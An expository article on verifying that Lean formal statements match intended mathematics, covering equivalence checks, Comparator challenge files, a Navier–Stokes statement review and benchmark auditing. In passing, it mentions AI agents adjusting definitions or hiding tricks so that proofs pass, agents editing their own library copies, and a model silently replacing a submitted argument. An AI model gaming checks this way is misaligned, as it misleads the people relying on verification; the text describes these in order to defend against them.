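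A program then checks whether the proof term has this form. It can check a proof from any source, so a stronger prover can find more derivations without making the test less strict. The project's own search, which uses no language model, recognized 266 of 407 equivalent pairs. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs, the program accepted 330.

The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs from the GPT-5.6 Sol experiment, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Human labellers had originally marked all 104 as equivalent, and Li and colleagues re-examined 88 of them because their programs had not accepted them in both directions. The search made no false acceptances among the 832 pairs already labelled non-equivalent, which is more convincing. Li and colleagues still treat an acceptance as evidence of a faithful reformulation, not proof, because a library rewrite may connect unrelated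 theorems even when the library can prove the rewrite's conditions.

Auditing the proofs cannot rule out every unfaithful formalization. For example, the weaker version of the theorem about largest elements, which covers only sets that contain 0, implies the full theorem. Given any nonempty S, add 0 and let m be the largest element of the enlarged set. If m were not in S, then m would be 0, so every element of S would be at most 0. That would make S equal to {0}, which contains m, a contradiction. This proof relies on the weaker version, yet most reviewers would not call that version a faithful translation.

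### A faithful pair that fails

Problem 1 of the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the average of the 90 numbers n sin n°, for n = 2, 4, …, 180, is cot 1°. In the reference, the left side is 1/90 times a sum. In one candidate from Li and colleagues, each term of the sum is divided by 90:

(1/90) · Σ aₙ = cot 1°  and  Σ (aₙ/90) = cot 1°

Two library equations connect these. One turns (1/90) · x into x/90, and the other moves a division inside a sum. SemantEq's search finds this chain if it is allowed two rewrites in a row, but its default limit is one.

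The machine translation behind this candidate also numbers the terms of the sum differently, and the search does not settle that pair. The renumbering is trivial to a reader, but a Lean proof usually has to state how the two sets of indices correspond and show that matching terms are equal, which the search is not designed to do. A strong prover could avoid this by proving the trigonometric identity from scratch in each direction, but the restrictions rule out that shortcut.

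Giving the search almost nine times as much computing time let it prove at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs. A reviewer should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to read the candidate, not as a finding that it is wrong.

### Testing what follows from a statement

If no reference exists, a reviewer can still test whether the right consequences follow from the candidate. The theorem about largest elements should give a largest element of {3, 5}:

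```lean
example : ∃ m ∈ ({3, 5} : Finset ℕ), ∀ n ∈ ({3, 5} : Finset ℕ), n ≤ m :=
  exists_largest {3, 5} (by simp)
```

This compiles with the intended theorem. It fails with the version that requires 0 ∈ S, because 0 is not in {3, 5}. It also fails with the version that swaps the quantifiers, because the conclusion has the wrong form. The proof has to apply the candidate directly, because an automated prover run on the example would find the number 5 without using the theorem.

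A statement can also have consequences it should not have. If the formalizer forgot the hypothesis that S is nonempty, `exists_largest ∅` would give a largest element of the empty set. Checking only the desired consequences would miss this error, because a statement that is too strong still implies all of them.

Han and colleagues based ShadowBench's metric on this idea. For each intended theorem T, they prepare consequences S₁, …, Sₙ that together imply T. A candidate passes if it implies every Sᵢ and follows from all of them together. For example, if T is "A implies both B₁ and B₂", then S₁ can be "A implies B₁" and S₂ can be "A implies B₂".

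Logically, this is the same as proving equivalence with T, split into smaller pieces. The main practical difference from BEq+ is that the checking proofs are written before there is a candidate to check, with versions for common differences in notation. A model drafted them, Lean checked them and experts reviewed them, which took about ten minutes per problem. The resulting metric agreed with the experts far more often than the model judges did. However, the preparation starts from a reference, and Han and colleagues had to withdraw one problem because its reference contained an error.

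### Can fingerprints certify meaning?

*The Faithfulness Gap* proposes testing a candidate's consequences without a reference formalization. A language model reads the informal theorem and writes *probes*, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and automatic tactics get 30 seconds to decide whether each one follows from the candidate. A score measures how well the pattern of results, called the candidate's "fingerprint", matches the expected pattern. The candidate is then accepted, rejected or sent to a person.

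To get informative probes, the method also changes the informal theorem mechanically, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and asks the model for statements that distinguish the two versions. One case study used the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The candidate formalization omitted "closed". A probe about 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) exposed the error, because 1/x is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

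On a benchmark of Lean statements with deliberately introduced errors, the method detected 89.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model judge detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. On 384 real machine translations, the method's agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 between the experts.

These results would make the method a good filter, but the errors in the main benchmark belong to the same classes that the probes are designed to detect. The paper also gives the benchmark's size as 2,183 pairs, while its breakdown adds up to 2,132. The abstract reports a detection rate of 41.2% for type-checking, but the results give 11.4% for type-checking alone and 41.2% for a test of whether a prover can prove the statement.

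A more basic problem with the paper's claim to "certify" faithfulness is that it defines a faithful candidate as one provably equivalent to most formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept. As noted above, any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense. The paper's own example of an unfaithful statement, the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, is provable, and so is the correct statement, so the definition counts both as faithful.

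The fingerprints have the same defect. If a candidate is provable, a probe follows from it exactly when the probe itself is provable, so a perfect prover would give all provable candidates the same fingerprint. The method can distinguish the swapped version from the correct one only because its prover stops early, before finding the shortcuts. The paper's theorem guaranteeing detection assumes that the prover never stops early on a relevant probe and that some probes reveal the error, but these assumptions cannot both hold for a provable candidate.

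In another of the case studies, the fingerprint test accepts a false statement. The source statement is that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective. The candidate replaces groups with monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. The paper classes this as a difference of convention that no probe can detect, and flags it with a separate check of the statement's types. But a probe about the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b would have exposed the error. This map is a monoid homomorphism with trivial kernel, since only (0, 0) goes to 0, but it is not injective, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1.

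In discussing limitations, the paper recommends using the method to decide what experts should review first, which is a more accurate description than "certify". The paper's translation system made errors in 19.4% of outputs. If the benchmark's rates applied to 1,000 such outputs, the method would flag for review about 174 of the 194 faulty ones and about 24 faithful ones.

### Trusting the reference or the translators

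Proving a candidate equivalent to a reference gives people as much confidence in the candidate as they have in the reference. If the reference omits a hypothesis, a candidate with the same omission will pass and a correct one will probably fail. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean statements (32%), so they had to correct the references before using them to score translations.

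Without a reference formalization, a project can have two people or systems formalize the same source separately and then try to prove the results equivalent. If there is a restricted derivation in only one direction, the version that implies the other is probably stronger, and the reviewer can look for the hypothesis that differs.

As with model judges, agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if the translators make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 30% of the statements wrong, independently of the other, and when both are wrong they make the same mistake half the time. With a perfect equivalence test, they would agree on 53.5% of the statements, and about 8% of the translations they agreed on would be wrong. If they instead got the same 30% of statements wrong in the same way, they would agree on every statement, and 30% of the translations would be wrong.

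Several samples from one model are closer to the second case. Zenan Li and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping such samples by provable equivalence and choosing one from the largest group. When Poiroux and colleagues rebuilt the method in Lean with BEq+, it worked no better than choosing the sample whose wording was most similar to the others. One reason may be that the samples share mistakes. Another is that BEq+ misses many equivalences, so correct samples can end up in separate groups.

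Two people are more independent than two samples, but they still read the same source. Both might include N = 1 if they are given only the English text of Green's Problem 58, and their formalizations would then be easy to prove equivalent even though both were wrong. It is better if one of them works from the original paper or knows the field, and if neither sees the other's Lean before both have finished.

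## Making sure the proof proves the statement that was checked

All the checks so far are wasted if the submitted proof proves a different statement. A person who gets stuck may add a hypothesis and forget to remove it, or an AI agent may adjust a definition until its proof compiles. A reader could easily miss either change in a development of several thousand lines.

The usual remedy is to keep two files. A *trusted statement file* contains the reviewed statement, any definitions it needs beyond Mathlib, and `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean users call it a challenge file. For the theorem about largest elements, it would be:

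```lean
import Mathlib

theorem exists_largest (S : Finset ℕ) (h : S.Nonempty) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ n ∈ S, n ≤ m := by
  sorry
```

The solver writes a second file that repeats the theorem and proves it, with whatever lemmas and definitions the proof needs. A program then compares the two files. Once the comparison succeeds, a person needs to read only the first, smaller file. Rute (2025) described this method when he recommended SafeVerify, an early such program. The method's advantage came up again in the forum discussion where Böving (2025) announced what became Comparator.

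It helps if the trusted file is older than the proof, because then nobody can have fitted the statement to the argument, though the statement can still be a misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* reports two such cases from 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The other was a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The collection already contained Lean statements of both problems when the results were announced, and formal proofs written against those statements confirmed the results.

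### What Comparator requires

The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The Lean Language Reference calls it the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk cases such as prize competitions. The user supplies both files, the names of the theorems to check, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes the procedure.

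The submitted theorem must have exactly the trusted statement. Comparator compares the terms that Lean produces from the text, so line breaks make no difference, but a reworded statement fails even if it is equivalent. Suppose the solver would rather write "S is not equal to the empty set" than `S.Nonempty`. The solver can prove that version first and derive the trusted one from it:

```lean
theorem largest_of_ne (S : Finset ℕ) (h : S ≠ ∅) :
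    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ n ∈ S, n ≤ m :=
  ...   -- the solver's proof

theorem exists_largest (S : Finset ℕ) (h : S.Nonempty) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ n ∈ S, n ≤ m :=
  largest_of_ne S h.ne_empty
```

The reviewer then doesn't have to judge whether the two wordings agree, because the solver has derived the trusted statement in Lean.

Every definition that the statement depends on must be identical too. The Lean statement of Gromov's theorem is the same whether `HasPolynomialGrowth` requires its bound for every n or only for n > 0, but the theorem is false with the first definition. If the trusted file had one version and the submission had the other, Comparator would reject the submission even though the two theorem statements match word for word. The comparison includes the Mathlib definitions that the statement depends on. The solver can freely choose definitions that only the proof uses.

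Mathlib changes, so the same text can mean something different after an update. *Formal Conjectures* therefore ties each frozen copy of its collection to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib. Anyone who reviews a trusted file should record the Lean and Mathlib versions with it.

The submission may use only the permitted axioms. This needs a separate check because a solver can declare a missing lemma as an axiom without changing the theorem statement, whereas adding it as a hypothesis would change the statement and fail the first comparison. The permitted axioms are normally Lean's three standard ones, which rules out `sorry`. It also rules out proofs that rely on compiled code for a calculation, since Lean records trust in its compiler as a further axiom. Such a proof may be honest, but it depends on far more software than the kernel. Because the user can permit more axioms, a claim that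 a proof "passed Comparator" should list the ones that were permitted.

Finally, the kernel must accept the whole submission again from scratch. Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary programs, so Comparator does not rely on a successful compilation. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the statements and replays the proof through the kernel.

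Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator to judge every submission in their test of AI systems on Erdős problems. They also kept the AI agent and the checker in separate containers and passed only the submission's source text between them, so any changes an agent made to its own copy of Mathlib or the problem had no effect on the verdict. Reservoir's *lean-eval*, a benchmark from the Lean FRO, similarly separates files the solver may edit from those it should leave alone.

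### SafeVerify and the Lean community's checklist

SafeVerify compares a compiled target file with a compiled submission. Each theorem in the target must appear in the submission with the same name and statement, and each finished definition must have the same content. SafeVerify also replays both files through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the PutnamBench leaderboard has used it for some submissions. SafeVerify does not replay imported files by default, and users must provide their own sandbox, so Comparator is the safer choice for unreviewed code from strangers or AI agents. *Formal Conjectures* uses both programs.

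Many people who claim a result have no trusted statement file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a short guide for them and for anyone they are trying to convince. It lists five things to check: that the code is in a proper Lean project, that the project compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, that the proof uses only the standard axioms, and that it proves what the author claims. The third check is needed because a project can compile without errors when the build leaves out that file.

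The guide treats the last question as the difficult one. One common confusion is between stating a result and proving it. Lean accepts this line:

```lean
def SumClaim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

The line names a false proposition but does not prove it. Someone can also give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a different statement and then prove it. Mathlib contains versions of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the guide requires confirmation by a Lean expert as part of verification.

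### Problems that ask for an answer

Some problems ask for a number, a set or a formula as well as a proof. The trusted file then has two gaps. Comparator's documentation gives a small example:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The solver may replace the first `sorry` with 38 and prove that 37 < 38. Comparator lets the solver change only the definitions the user has listed as open, and checks that each keeps its name and type. It can't require these definitions to stay identical, since the solver has to fill them in.

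*Formal Conjectures* used to put the gap inside the theorem. This caused trouble with a question as simple as the value of 1/2 · 2:

```lean
-- the answer decides the type
theorem half_twice : 1 / 2 * 2 = sorry := by sorry

-- the type comes first
def half_twice.answer : ℚ := sorry
theorem half_twice : 1 / 2 * 2 = half_twice.answer := by sorry
```

In the first version, both the natural number 0 and the rational number 1 are correct. In the second version, the *companion answer* is a separate definition whose type the author fixes in advance, so only the rational number 1 is correct.

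The companion design also suits Comparator, which requires the theorem statement to stay the same. When the gap was inside the theorem, filling it in changed the statement. Now the solver changes only the companion definition. The maintainers can also hide a known answer by resetting that definition, which is useful for testing AI systems on solved problems.

Fixing the type does not make the answer informative. A solver could define `half_twice.answer` as `1 / 2 * 2`. Both sides of the equation would then be the same expression, and the proof would be `rfl`. Comparator's documentation has a more striking example:

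```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is True or False. If the solver enters `RiemannHypothesis` instead, the theorem becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the statement is true. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every filled-in definition, possibly by a person.

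Some answers obviously just restate the question, such as "the smallest n with this property" when the problem asks for that n. Formulas are harder to judge. If a problem asks for a formula for 1² + 2² + … + n², the intended answer is n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, and repeating the sum would clearly not count. But a solver might define a function that starts at 0 and adds one square at each step. This function gives the right value for every n, but it is the same sum in different notation. Axiom's *verify_proof*, the documentation for another proof checker, leaves it to the user to judge whether an answer is a "closed-form solution", because the term is ambiguous and what it covers may be a philosophical question that can't be settled in Lean.

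An author can sometimes avoid the difficulty by stating the possible answers as propositions to prove or disprove. For yes-or-no problems, *Formal Conjectures* now states the proposition itself, and the solver proves either it or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom took a similar approach to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed for the plane if points at distance 1 must have different colours. The version in *Formal Conjectures* asked for the number. Since the answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, they replaced that version with three conjectures, one for each value, and asked for a proof or disproof of each. Proving any one settles the problem, but disproving one leaves the other two open. This approach works only when the possible answers are few and known in advance.

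### What remains trusted

After Comparator accepts a proof, the user still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator itself, the sandbox, the operating system, and the hardware. Above all, the user relies on whoever reviewed the trusted statement. Everything the trusted file imports must also be trustworthy, and the user must not have compiled the submission earlier in the same place, because that could have altered the trusted file. Many users download a precompiled copy of Mathlib to save time, which is fine as long as they trust that nobody has changed its definitions.

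Checking a proof with a second kernel reduces reliance on the first. Comparator can also run nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Lean's developers list several more and run a public site where anyone can submit their own kernel. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its developers can look for.

Faults in checking software have let false results through, including a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the fault was in the kernel and also affected Comparator. Lean's developers rejected the disproof in a postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, and released a repair within an hour of the report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that nanoda had also accepted the disproof, and that Isabelle and many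 other proof assistants have had such bugs. Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong evidence but not a guarantee. The practical advice is to keep both kernels up to date and rerun important proofs after a repair, which takes computing time but no new mathematics.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that the Lean FRO expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the FRO and the Mathlib Initiative had checked that the code states the right hypothesis and proves it, and had used independent checkers. Alpöge later said that a reported length of 250,000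 pages had been a joke, and that the code was messy but compiles. Until someone writes an explanation that people can follow, mathematicians who accept the result are relying on the proof-checking programs and on the people who read the statement.

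## A worked check: two Lean statements of the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They relate the fluid's velocity u and pressure p, at each position x and time t, to its viscosity ν (its internal friction) and to an external force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f  and  ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the external force. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible.

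In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth. (A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order.) Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Where the fluid is | External force | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every admissible starting velocity leads to a good solution |
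| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every admissible starting velocity leads to a good solution |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed | Some admissible starting velocity and force have no good solution |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Allowed | Some admissible starting velocity and force have no good solution |

An admissible starting velocity is smooth and satisfies ∇·u = 0. An admissible force is smooth and decays quickly with time. A good solution is smooth for all t ≥ 0. In A and C, the starting velocity and force must also decay quickly at large distances, and the solution's total kinetic energy must stay bounded. In B and D, the starting velocity, force and solution must all be periodic over the box.

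A and C could both be true, because A covers only the case with no force, while C allows one. But for any given viscosity, at least one of them must be true. If A is false, some starting velocity has no good solution without a force, and that velocity with f = 0 establishes C. A Lean theorem that said "A or C" would therefore have a trivial proof that didn't show which one holds. The same applies to B and D, so a formalizer has to state the alternatives separately.

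### An end time that can't be infinite

The LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems repository contains Lean versions of the Clay problems. In December 2025, in the discussion Böving started, Rute said that this repository and *Formal Conjectures* came close to supplying trusted statement files for open problems, and warned that such statements could be misformalized.

Five days later, Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked the Lean community's forum about a public claim to have a Lean proof. No complete proof had appeared, but Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement that the claimant said he was using. It came from LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, and it defined the existence of a solution like this:

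```lean
def ExistenceOfSmoothSolution (problem : MillenniumProblem) : Prop :=
  ∃ sol : SmoothSolution problem.nse, sol.T = (⊤ : WithTop ℝ)
```

Here `sol.T` is the time at which the solution ends, and `WithTop ℝ` consists of the real numbers and one extra element, ⊤, for infinity. The definition is supposed to require a solution that never ends. But `T` has type ℝ, so Lean converts a real number to `WithTop ℝ` before comparing it with ⊤, and no real number becomes infinite when Lean converts it. Mirek Olšák posted a short refutation about an hour after Skrivan described the fault. Lightly rewritten, it is:

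```lean
example (problem : MillenniumProblem)
    (h : ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem) : False := by
  obtain ⟨sol, hT⟩ := h
  simp at hT
```

The proof assumes that a solution exists, extracts the equation `T = ⊤`, and uses `simp` to reduce it to a contradiction. Eric Wieser later suggested replacing the whole argument with `nofun`, which tells Lean that the assumption has no possible cases.

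A reviewer would have found this fault by writing down the type of each variable or by looking for a coercion around `sol.T`. A test lemma would also have exposed it. A fluid at rest with no force stays at rest forever, so it should count as a solution that never ends, but an attempt to prove this in Lean would have failed.

### Fields with default contents

The second fault was in the definition of a solution, which was a *structure*. A structure in Lean bundles several named fields, such as a velocity, an end time and proofs that the velocity satisfies certain conditions. The author can give a field a default, which Lean uses if nobody supplies anything else. But a default is not a requirement, as a small example shows:

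```lean
structure PositiveFunction where
  f : ℤ → ℤ
  domain : Set ℤ := Set.univ
  positive : ∀ x ∈ domain, 0 < f x

example : PositiveFunction :=
  { f := fun _ => -1, domain := ∅, positive := by simp }
```

This structure was presumably meant to describe a function that is positive at every integer, since the default domain is the set of all integers. The example replaces that domain with the empty set. The condition `positive` then applies to no integers, and Lean accepts the constant −1 as a "positive function". The simplest repair is to delete the `domain` field and write `∀ x, 0 < f x`. If the field has to stay, another field can require a proof of `domain = Set.univ`.

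The Navier–Stokes structure had a `domain` field of this kind, for the positions and times at which the equations must hold. Its definition of breakdown was, roughly, that some solution cannot continue past its end time. Skrivan saw how to refute this, and Olšák wrote the proof. From any solution `sol`, it builds a longer one:

```lean
{ sol with
  T := sol.T + 1
  domain := ∅
  ... }   -- one-line proofs of the remaining conditions
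```

The words `sol with` copy the given solution and change the listed fields. The copy ends one unit of time later, and because its domain is empty, it automatically meets the equations and the smoothness conditions. Every solution therefore has a longer one, so breakdown never happens.

Searching for contradictory hypotheses would have missed this fault, because the conditions on a solution were too easy to satisfy. Reading the whole definition would have revealed it if the reader had checked whether someone could override each `:=`. Testing a non-example would also have revealed it, because a velocity field that violates the equations qualifies as a solution when the domain is empty.

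The full formal statement was that either every problem has a smooth solution or some problem has a breakdown. Olšák's two theorems refute both halves, though refuting the first also requires an example of a `MillenniumProblem`, since a claim about every problem is true if there are none. Less than four hours after Skrivan's first message, Olšák posted a complete file, which he jokingly called his "full end-to-end Lean solution".

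Correcting the two definitions would not have been enough. Olšák pointed out that one would expect the two halves to be negations of each other, which would make the statement true by the law of excluded middle. Skrivan also worried that an AI system might find such a trick and hide it in a long, respectable-looking proof.

Olšák reported the faults to the repository on 3 January 2026. He thought experts would probably have to rewrite the statement, because the group had found three flaws before looking at any deep mathematics. The thread that Freeman started does not record a repair.

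### A replacement with a hole in its first draft

Skrivan posted a new version in the same thread that afternoon. It was much closer to the official text, but its conditions on the starting velocity were only these:

```lean
structure InitialVelocityCondition (v₀ : ℝ³ → ℝ³) : Prop where
  smooth : ContDiff ℝ ∞ v₀
  decay : ∀ n : ℕ, ∀ K > 0, ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x,
    ‖iteratedFDeriv ℝ n v₀ x‖ ≤ C / (1 + ‖x‖)^K
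```

The official condition that the starting velocity has divergence zero is missing. This makes breakdown easy to prove:

1. Let the starting velocity be v₀(x) = e^(−|x|²) x, which points away from the origin everywhere. It is smooth and dies off quickly, and its divergence at the origin is 3.
2. Let the force be 0.
3. Any solution has divergence 0 at every time t > 0. Since it is smooth up to t = 0, it has divergence 0 at t = 0 too.
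4. So no solution starts from v₀.

The draft's breakdown theorem was therefore trivially true, and its existence theorem was false. Comparing the draft with the official text clause by clause would have caught the omission, and so would trying to disprove the existence theorem.

Skrivan was unsure about two other points, and both are harmless. The first was whether the equation should hold at t = 0 or only afterwards. The velocity and pressure are smooth up to t = 0, so the equation there follows by continuity, as long as the time derivative at 0 is taken from the right. The second was that Lean measures the size of a higher derivative with a single norm, while the official text bounds each partial derivative separately. These differ by at most a constant factor, which the constant C absorbs.

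Skrivan then followed the official text more closely and submitted all four alternatives to *Formal Conjectures*. A May 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* includes the divergence condition and gives Fefferman's number for each condition next to the Lean clause.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of alternatives C and D. An internal AI model had found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean. The formal statement was the one from *Formal Conjectures* with only superficial changes, although the introduction to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository does not mention that collection. Skrivan had written the original statement eight months earlier, so he could not have tailored it to this proof.

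### Clause by clause

C and D claim that no good solution exists. Such a claim becomes too easy if the conditions on the starting velocity and force are too loose, as in the first draft, or if the conditions on a solution are too strict. The opposite errors make it harder to prove. The May 2026 copy has the right condition in each of these places:

| Official condition | In the Lean statement | If it were missing |
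|---|---|---|
| The starting velocity has divergence 0 | Required | C and D would be trivial |
| The force is smooth for all t ≥ 0 | Required on all of space and all times from 0 | C and D would be trivial, because smooth u and p can satisfy the equation only if f is smooth |
| The force and all its derivatives die off quickly | Bounds on derivatives in space and time | More forces would qualify, so C and D might be easier (the first draft bounded only derivatives in space) |
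| The solution's energy stays bounded (C only) | The velocity is square-integrable at each time, and the integral stays below a fixed bound | More flows would count as solutions, so C would be harder |
| The pressure repeats with the box (D only) | Required | More flows would count as solutions, so D would be harder |

The energy condition needs both integrability and a bound on the integral. Lean gives the integral of a non-integrable function the value 0, so a flow with infinite energy would satisfy the bound alone.

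The pressure condition comes from a list of corrections attached to the official description, so a reviewer who read only the main text could mistake it for an addition. Without it, the pressure could fall steadily in one direction and push the whole fluid past the force. A proof of D would also have to rule out all these drifting flows.

The smoothness condition on a solution, which Lean displays as `ContDiffOn ℝ (↑⊤)`, contains an arrow that is easy to overlook. In current Mathlib, `↑⊤` means "derivatives of every order", while `⊤` without the arrow means "analytic", a stricter condition that requires a power series to describe the function near each point. Without the arrow, C would be trivial. An analytic solution has an analytic starting velocity, so any admissible starting velocity that is smooth but not analytic would have no solution.

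The file correctly defines divergence as the trace of the derivative. If the velocity is not differentiable, the result is 0 by default, but this is harmless because the statement separately requires smoothness. The file also has five lemmas about divergence, covering the default value, the zero field, constant fields, sums and multiples. A definition that always returned 0 would satisfy all five. A better test is the field v(x) = x, whose divergence in three dimensions is 3.

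The official wording, "Take ν > 0", is unclear about whether a proof has to cover every viscosity or only one. OpenAI claims the result for every positive viscosity, but the two readings are equivalent. If u(x, t) solves the equations with viscosity ν, then c·u(x, ct) solves them with viscosity cν, for any c > 0, once the pressure and force are rescaled to match. All the other conditions carry over, so breakdown at one viscosity implies breakdown at every other.

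Two known cases could serve as further tests. A fluid at rest with no force satisfies every condition on a solution, so those conditions do not contradict each other. The definitions also work in any number of dimensions, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for all time in two dimensions without a force. A Lean disproof of the two-dimensional version would reveal a mistake in the definitions. Wieser recommended adding known results for this reason, but Skrivan left out the official description's partial results because stating them might require tools that Mathlib lacked.

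### Who has checked the result

OpenAI provides instructions for checking its proofs with Comparator, but a person still has to read the trusted file. OpenAI's statement differs only superficially from the *Formal Conjectures* original, so it should be easy to derive the original from it in Lean and give Comparator the original as its target.

No named reviewer appears to have published a clause-by-clause comparison of OpenAI's final statement with the official one. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) wrote that someone had "presumably" checked the statement carefully by then, but didn't name anyone. Other mathematicians describe the result in the same terms as OpenAI. For example, *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) calls it forced breakdown in all of space and in the repeating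 box. This suggests that they accept the claim, but it doesn't show whether they have read the Lean.

The most detailed outside examination concerns the proof rather than the statement. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but found that it does not follow the written argument. One lemma in the written proof bounds the output of an operation using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five. Another bound, on the effect of the pressure, has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

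Bastounis and colleagues explain such differences with an experiment. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for x ≥ −1, which relied on the wrong factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem, even though the submitted argument was still wrong.

They conclude that the written Navier–Stokes proof needs the same peer review as any other. That is right, although a checked lemma with five derivatives instead of four is still some evidence for the written lemma. By Pollack's rule, this doesn't affect a reader who only wants to know whether C and D are true. It matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument or reuse a lemma from the paper.

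Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have begun to make the written argument readable. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) works through the construction of the main flow in full and explains its core with a new model. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance. The main flow does not satisfy the equations exactly. One part of the error vanishes very quickly towards the singularity, and the second part has a special form but need not be small. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), uses rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel the second part. This is a human check on the mathematics that does not depend on the Lean code, but it doesn't replace a review of the Lean statement.

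### Does a forced breakdown count?

The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets it in motion. Its speed grows without bound in finite time, while its energy stays finite. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest, so the example does not settle A or B.

The official conditions allow a force f but require it to remain smooth. Without that requirement, one could choose an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite and solve the first equation for f, because any incompressible flow satisfies the equations with a suitable force. An f found this way normally becomes infinite as well. For it to remain smooth, the huge terms for acceleration, friction and pressure have to cancel almost exactly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that earlier constructions of this kind for related equations fell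 short because the force was not smooth enough.

The official text includes the force deliberately. Fefferman's description mentions it explicitly in C and D and sets conditions for it. In Erdős Problem 728, by contrast, the trivial answer was possible because nobody had written down a condition to exclude it. In the forum thread, Wieser quoted the description's reason for offering four alternatives, which was to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". A Lean statement that required f = 0 in C would therefore be a misformalization, even though some specialists might find it more interesting.

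Many specialists had meant the unforced problem when they spoke of Navier–Stokes. While writing his draft, Skrivan was surprised to find that the existence statement assumes no force while the breakdown statement allows one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on forced breakdown, treated C and D as a route to the Clay problem but knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He said that closing the gap to Navier–Stokes would be remarkable. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His view is the best evidence of what the official wording was meant to allow.

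The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* was more doubtful. It called the force the central issue and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company was unsure about the formal criteria. That is weak evidence, since a company can have other reasons not to claim a prize, and C and D explicitly allow a force. In any case, according to The Dreamers, the Clay Institute considers a solution only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

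The unforced problem remains open, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes in proposing a way to disprove B. That paper also comes with a Lean library, but its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers. The Navier–Stokes equations enter only through the theorems' hypotheses, which the paper says nobody has yet proved in Lean for actual flows.

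## Auditing a whole benchmark

AI developers compare provers by the share of problems that each one solves in a fixed collection, called a benchmark. A benchmark can contain thousands of formal statements, and experts don't have time to give each one the full review that a single important theorem deserves. An audit in stages uses their time better:

1. Freeze a copy of the collection and record its Lean and Mathlib versions.
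2. Run cheap automatic detectors on every statement.
3. Have experts read the flagged statements and a random sample of the rest.
4. Classify each confirmed error by whether it raises or lowers scores.
5. Publish the corrections as a new version and keep the old one available.

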